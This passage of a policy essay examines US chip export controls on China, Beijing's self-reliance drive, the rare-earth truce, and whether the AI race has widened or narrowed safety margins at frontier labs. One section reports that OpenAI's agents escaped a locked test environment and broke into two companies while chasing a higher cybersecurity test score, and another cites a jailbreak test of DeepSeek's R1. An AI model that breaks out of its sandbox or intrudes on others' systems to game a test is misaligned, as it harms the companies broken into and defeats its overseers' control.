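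The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle this. If the official is right, the chip controls have worked better than the narrower gap suggests, because Chinese laboratories would be much further behind without American models to learn from. Tightening chip controls would then achieve less than tightening limits on access to the models, which fits Gan's finding that slowing the spread of discoveries lengthens a lead more than limiting hardware does.

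Distillation is cheap, so it would appeal to Chinese companies even without chip controls. The controls give them a stronger reason to use it, and may also make them less worried about offending American suppliers that already refuse to serve them.

### State money, Huawei and the chips Beijing turned away

The Chinese government's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised money three times: about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. Local governments, state banks and tax breaks provide a good deal more.

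The Chinese government has placed much of its hope in Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and American export restrictions pushed the two companies together. Until 2020, TSMC in Taiwan made Huawei's best chips, so SMIC had to compete with a much better manufacturer for Huawei's orders. After Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, SMIC gained a large customer that had no alternative. In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, which had been on the US Entity List since December 2020. Huawei also developed its own operating system after losing access to parts of Google's Android, and released a version for other companies to build on.

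Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip is the clearest sign that its position has hardened. Washington agreed in December 2025 to allow sales, but China did not let its companies buy freely. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance that they could buy some, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

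The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing seems to have wanted its companies to have the computing power without filling Chinese data centres with Nvidia chips. The American rule of 19 November on overseas data centres makes that compromise much harder.

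Chinese firms want the roughly 600,000 Nvidia H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong, but Beijing has withheld import approval because it is reluctant to depend more on American technology, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). The chips would add about a fifth to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use. Beijing is giving up that computing power now to protect Huawei's orders and to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. Chinese buyers are moving their spending to domestic suppliers anyway, according to *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026).

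### Was Beijing going to do this anyway?

China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls, which is the best objection to blaming the controls for it. Jin and colleagues point out that the five-year plans for 2016–20 and 2021–25 both made technological self-reliance a national priority. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and *Made in China 2025*, a 2015 industrial plan, set targets for making core components at home. On this view, the controls gave Chinese leaders an excuse for what they already intended to do, and lifting the controls would not change China's plans.

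The United States had also blocked chip sales to China before October 2022. In April 2015 Washington refused Intel a licence to supply processors for Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the fastest in the world with processors designed in China. Engineers had been developing that family of processors for about a decade, so the work began well before the refusal, but the refusal probably made the government keener to use them.

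A better question is whether China moved faster after the controls than it would have done without them, and the evidence on that is mixed:

- **State money** grew only a little faster. The 2024 fund was 69 percent larger than the 2019 one in yuan, but the economy had grown too. The three funds were equal to about 0.22, 0.21 and 0.25 percent of a year's output. The second fund followed Huawei's listing by five months and was no larger, relative to the economy, than the first.
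- **Science** shows no change that anyone has linked to the controls, since Chinese patents had been moving away from American research for two decades.
- **Companies** did change course. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed firms turned to Chinese suppliers more than unlisted ones did, with no difference between them beforehand. They also cite work by Han, Jiang and Mei, who found that export controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology.

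This pattern makes sense if the state always wanted self-reliance and the companies did not. Before 2023, Chinese buyers could choose domestic AI chips but overwhelmingly chose Nvidia's. Officials could pay for factories but could not easily persuade Alibaba to train its models on worse chips. The controls gave companies a commercial reason to buy domestic chips, as the government had been asking, and gave Chinese chip designers the customers they needed to improve their products.

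When Washington offered China better chips, the H200s, Beijing tightened its own limits, which suggests that it was not only reacting to pressure. It may have wanted independence all along, or four years of changing American rules may have convinced it that no offer would last. Either way, easing the controls now would probably not bring back the market that Nvidia had in 2022.

### Minerals and the truce

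China mines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics, and refines more than 90 percent of them. It has used this position to respond to American measures, sometimes within days.

| American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: new controls on memory and chipmaking tools | 3 December 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
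| April 2025: steep tariffs on Chinese goods | April 2025: licences required for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025: export restrictions extended to firms at least half owned by listed companies | 9 October 2025: controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign goods made with Chinese ones |
| November 2025: ownership rule suspended for a year | November 2025: October controls and the December 2024 ban suspended for about a year |

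In its October 2025 controls, China used a method against the United States that Washington had long used with chips. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that they were China's first rare-earth controls to cover products made in other countries with Chinese materials. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), another Reuters report, adds that they also covered battery technology and some industrial diamonds. China paused the controls after Xi and Trump met in South Korea.

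In November 2026, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the two governments formally extended their truce by two months, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. China's rare-earth pause now runs to 10 January 2027. After the summit, Beijing extended its separate suspension of curbs on other critical minerals to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). So short an extension could mean that a lasting deal is close, or that neither side wants to give up its means of pressure for long. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and plan to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

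China and the United States each gave up their newest measure but kept an older one that did more damage. China never suspended the export licences it introduced in April 2025, which cover dysprosium and terbium, metals used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The United States kept its main chip controls.

### Have the controls bought anything?

Washington has already traded chip controls for Chinese concessions. In July 2025, when it let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg that the H20 had been a negotiating chip in the trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to supplies of rare-earth magnets. Four months later, Washington relaxed the ownership rule in a similar exchange. Supporters of pressure can argue that the controls gave Washington more to offer in these talks.

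But the United States mostly got back what it had before the dispute. Its companies could buy Chinese rare earths without these licences until April 2025, when China imposed them in response to American tariffs. The ownership rule lasted six weeks before Washington suspended it in response to a Chinese threat. So far the two countries have bargained over the newest round of retaliation, and the rivalry that produced it continues.

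This is a problem for Salib's proposal that the United States should threaten to throttle trade until China accepts a binding deal on AI. China can also throttle trade and has shown that it is willing to. A US threat may still get China to negotiate, but China would make a threat of its own, and the likely result is a deal in which both sides withdraw their threats without agreeing to anything on AI.

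Finished chips are also losing value as a concession. An offer to sell the H200 is worth little to a government that leaves the chips in a warehouse, even if its companies want them. Beijing has shown more interest in what its factories cannot make. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Memory would help Huawei build more AI chips, and chipmaking tools would help even more. Those concessions are the most likely to win something substantial in return, but they would also do the most to free China from the controls. Washington could not take the tools back if the deal collapsed.

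## Whether the pressure has widened or narrowed safety margins

The United States has gained little from its chip controls in trade talks, but many defenders support the controls because they think keeping China behind gives American developers time to be careful. A developer's safety margin is the time, money and caution it devotes to making a technology safe beyond what it needs to win, and a long lead should allow a wide margin. Critics expect the contest with China to shrink the margin on both sides. Companies and governments have done enough since 2025 to allow a rough check of both views, although most of their actions have several possible causes.

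### A lead as breathing room

The fullest recent case for an American lead is *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published on 14 May 2026. It describes two scenarios. In the good one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap growing. In the bad one, Chinese models are a few months behind. Anthropic argues that such a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. It described the lead in May as "at least several months".

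Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese laboratories. It asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government help in exporting American AI, all of which would probably help its sales whether or not they made anyone safer. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, but Anthropic does not say in the paper how much of the lead should go to safety work, which could conflict with sales. In the good scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and the time gained is used to set rules and norms and to spread American AI abroad. Amodei was more specific earlier, when he suggested six months out of two years.

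### The race to the bottom

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the fear of losing the AI race does more damage than losing would. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. The belief is justified only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation, and the lead makes the country safer. Abiri disputes all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. A country that drops its safeguards for such a lead permanently gives up protection for a temporary advantage.

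Abiri's figures also count against relying on chip controls to hold a lead, because that gap closed while the controls were in force. Anthropic argues that smuggling, rented chips and distillation closed it, and that Washington could stop all three. Abiri's argument that good rules speed up innovation is weaker, because much of the research on that question concerns environmental regulation.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry most about losing control of AI altogether. They argue that a race leaves less time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. They say a race also draws people and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate.

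Rendall and his co-authors respond to the lead argument as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in 2024. He wanted the United States to race ahead and then "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. They reply that this would work only if China refrained from a preventive war and then either accepted American terms or lost to the United States with bearable losses. The US government would also have to care about alignment when the time came to use the lead, and they think the Trump administration has shown little sign of that. They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warn that it may start if Americans keep announcing a race.

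Most of this is reasoning about incentives, with few examples of anyone cutting corners on safety, and it applies mainly to racing by going faster. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and that accelerating uses up the time for care. A lead won by denying China chips could therefore leave time for caution even if Abiri is right about deregulation. Whether it has done so depends on how the companies and governments holding the lead have used it.

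### What companies promise if a competitor moves first

AI companies publish frameworks that describe the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. The frameworks of two leading companies now include clauses about competitors.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI might release even a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the earlier rules, OpenAI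 would have released nothing above "medium risk". OpenAI still called the framework its foundation in May 2026, and said in August that it would revise it.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company will do in any case from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened.

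An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Company and date | If this happens | The company's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It "may adjust" its requirements, under four conditions |
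| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they are safe | Match or exceed their safeguards, with delays if necessary |
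| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads turns the lead argument into company policy. The promise covers only the time the lead provides and applies only if Anthropic leads every competitor, so a two-year lead over China would not trigger it if OpenAI or Google were close behind. The other commitments are a form of conditional cooperation, since Anthropic will match its rivals' care if they can show that they are careful. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table leaves out.

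A Chinese company could trigger OpenAI's clause more easily, by releasing a powerful model with weak safeguards. Chip controls could therefore plausibly protect safety in the United States by delaying when a poorly guarded Chinese model is strong enough to let OpenAI relax its own safeguards. But neither clause mentions China, and an American rival could trigger either one too.

Both companies replaced firmer promises with weaker ones and gave competitors' behaviour as the reason. This supports the critics of racing, at least on what companies are willing to promise. It does not show that either company has tested a model less carefully.

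### OpenAI's pause

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its framework.

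OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the newest models meant for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and outside experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the breach had probably cost $4 million to $15 million in compute.

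This is the clearest case of a leading company widening its safety margin to its own disadvantage despite competition. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, about fifteen times as long as two weeks, so the lead over China was more than long enough. But OpenAI acted because of a breach and a worrying test result, and did not cite a lead over anyone as a reason. Its margin had also been too thin, since its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools.

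Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance organisation The Future Society, warned that if OpenAI kept slowing down alone, it could be "replaced by Anthropic", another American company. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports his view that any pause has to cover the whole industry.

### The calls to slow down

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it within a day or so, according to Fortune (2026), including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. A copy of the list from the first day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, with nearly half (533) from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the signatories, 267 were anonymous.

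Frontier lab employees who signed an open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The letter, most of which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes both companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

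Critics replied quickly. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists their charges: regulatory capture (rules that suit the companies already on top), virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of companies asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. OpenAI's pause gives the last charge some support, though a company that can stop for two weeks may not be able to stop for a year. The charge of naivety seems weaker, because anyone who distrusts China should want better tools for checking whether it has slowed down. Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, because the effect of any new rule on smaller competitors depends on details that the statement leaves open.

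The calls became more direct in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). The lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked the laboratories to coordinate, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). On 12 September Amodei argued in an essay that leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied "Dario is right", and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps.

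Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, described the calls as a way to keep market dominance. It noted that the same companies were still adding computing power, preparing new models and planning to sell shares. The newspaper has reasons to discredit American companies, but a columnist made much the same accusation in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells AI chips, opposed any slowdown. "Run as fast as you can," he told a conference in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

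All of this is better evidence of what executives fear than of what they will do. By December Amodei said that a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted that it would last. He preferred measures to slow AI worldwide, including chip export controls and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. Both slow China far more than they slow the United States, so an official in Beijing could reasonably interpret them as a proposal that China slow down first.

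### What Chinese laboratories publish

According to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse weapons-related requests far more often than leading American models.

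These figures come from a competitor and measure different things. The count of laboratories measures publication, so a company that tests without publishing looks the same as one that does not test. Anthropic also gives no matching count for American laboratories. Since 2023 Beijing has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, but much of that assessment concerns political content, and companies do not usually publish the results. American companies have legal reasons to publish. OpenAI (2026) issued a document in May to show how its practices fit a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The jailbreak result is more direct evidence because it measures how a model behaves. It suggests that DeepSeek put much less work into safeguards, or that its work was less effective.

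There are reasons to think the chip shortage caused this. Monitoring like OpenAI's takes roughly the same share of compute at large and small laboratories, but a fixed set of tests takes a larger share at a small one. If a full set takes one unit of compute, it uses 1 percent of the compute at a laboratory with 100 units and 10 percent at one with 10. A company already struggling to serve its customers would find the larger share hard to spare.

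But none of the figures can confirm it. They don't compare Chinese companies that have many chips with those that have few, and there is no useful earlier period for comparison, because the controls began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Refusing a malicious request also takes little compute, so DeepSeek's 94 percent is probably due more to the company's priorities than to a shortage of chips. The most informative comparison would be how much compute individual companies used for testing before and after they lost a supply of chips, and the November rule on rented chips may make that comparison possible.

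Jin and colleagues argue, on weak evidence, that the controls encouraged Chinese laboratories to release open models. If so, the controls may also have reduced safety, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. A longer American lead would not fix that problem.

### China as a reason not to regulate

Opponents of AI legislation argued that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct" and offered export controls as the way to make room for rules.

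American politicians have used the argument without drawing his conclusion. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which Congress did not enact. Abiri recounts that its supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. In August 2026 David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, attacked the idea of a federal regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue driving licences. It would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when calls for a slowdown grew louder in September, Trump resisted them and lashed out at Anthropic.

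If a lead made governments more willing to regulate, the American government should show some sign of it, because Trump believes the United States is ahead. Rendall et al. quote him saying "We are leading China, and all others". Yet he has not concluded that the country can slow down. Sacks's argument applies to a lead of any size, since a country that is two years ahead can still object to being only one year ahead. Anthropic could reply that a lead of several months is too short to change anyone's mind, and that nobody has yet seen how Washington would behave with a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is true, but it means the claim that a lead makes governments more willing to regulate is still a prediction.

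Evidence of danger has moved Washington to act. According to Axios, the administration took on an unprecedented role as gatekeeper of new models after Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The lead over China had not suddenly changed that month. The three state laws also show that the China argument has not blocked every rule.

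### Talking to Beijing while tightening the controls

Amodei also told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, China had shown little interest when American officials raised AI safety. He thought truly convincing evidence of danger might change this. In November 2024 Biden and Xi did agree that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their written accounts of the meeting. Sixteen days later the United States imposed new controls on memory and chipmaking tools.

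Pressure and talks both continued in 2026. Trump and Xi held a summit in September, the same month as the American accusations about distillation. Afterwards the United States announced a dialogue between the two governments on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). (The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) The channel doesn't require either side to slow down, but it could matter a good deal if one country's agents broke into the other's systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, and someone had to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

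The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, within days of the American rule on remote access to chips. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The written commitment of 2026 is therefore less precise than that of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

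The rule did not visibly damage the talks. The leaders still discussed AI, and after the summit Beijing lengthened its suspension of curbs on critical minerals. There is also no sign that the rule helped. Both governments could endorse human control without giving up anything they wanted, so it is hard to credit American pressure for the endorsement. Harder subjects would better test whether controls and talks can be combined. If Washington asked China to limit its largest training runs, Beijing would very likely ask for chips or chipmaking tools in return, and the controls could then block a deal as SDI did at Reykjavik.

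Anthropic's expectation that talks go best from a position of great strength also remains untested, because these talks took place with a gap of months. So far the gap has been small enough for China to remain in the contest, and the results have been vague. A larger gap might bring firmer commitments or, as Gan's treaty model suggests, it might leave China less reason to sign anything that preserved its position.

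Falling behind could also narrow military safety margins. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. If China feared losing its ability to retaliate, it might automate more of its nuclear decisions, regardless of what its leaders had said in Shenzhen.

### The rival next door

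An American AI laboratory faces at least two kinds of competition, though Americans often speak of a single "AI race". The laboratory competes with other American companies for customers, researchers and investors, and its country competes with China. "Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by laboratory employees, names both pressures in one sentence. It is often unclear which of them led to a particular decision.

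Chip controls affect only the rivalry with China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one American laboratory is two months ahead of another and seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. If tighter controls extend the lead over the Chinese laboratory to 18 months, the leader still has only two months to work on safety before its American competitor catches up. It could use the longer lead only if the second laboratory also slowed down. In Armstrong's race model, too, the leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is of the nearest challenger.

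The record of the past two years fits this fairly well. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if the company is ahead of every other developer. The warning to OpenAI during its pause was about Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their frameworks with other developers in mind and did not single out Chinese ones. China comes up far more in arguments about legislation, where politicians and companies cite it as a reason to reject rules that would bind all American laboratories.

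Amodei's plan needs those rules. He told ChinaTalk that the Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", which he thought impossible for the United States and China. Controls would hold China back, and a law would let the American companies slow down together without any losing its place. The Trump administration has applied the controls unevenly and has mostly resisted the law. Without it, American companies are as likely to use the extra months gained from the controls to compete with each other as to work on safety.
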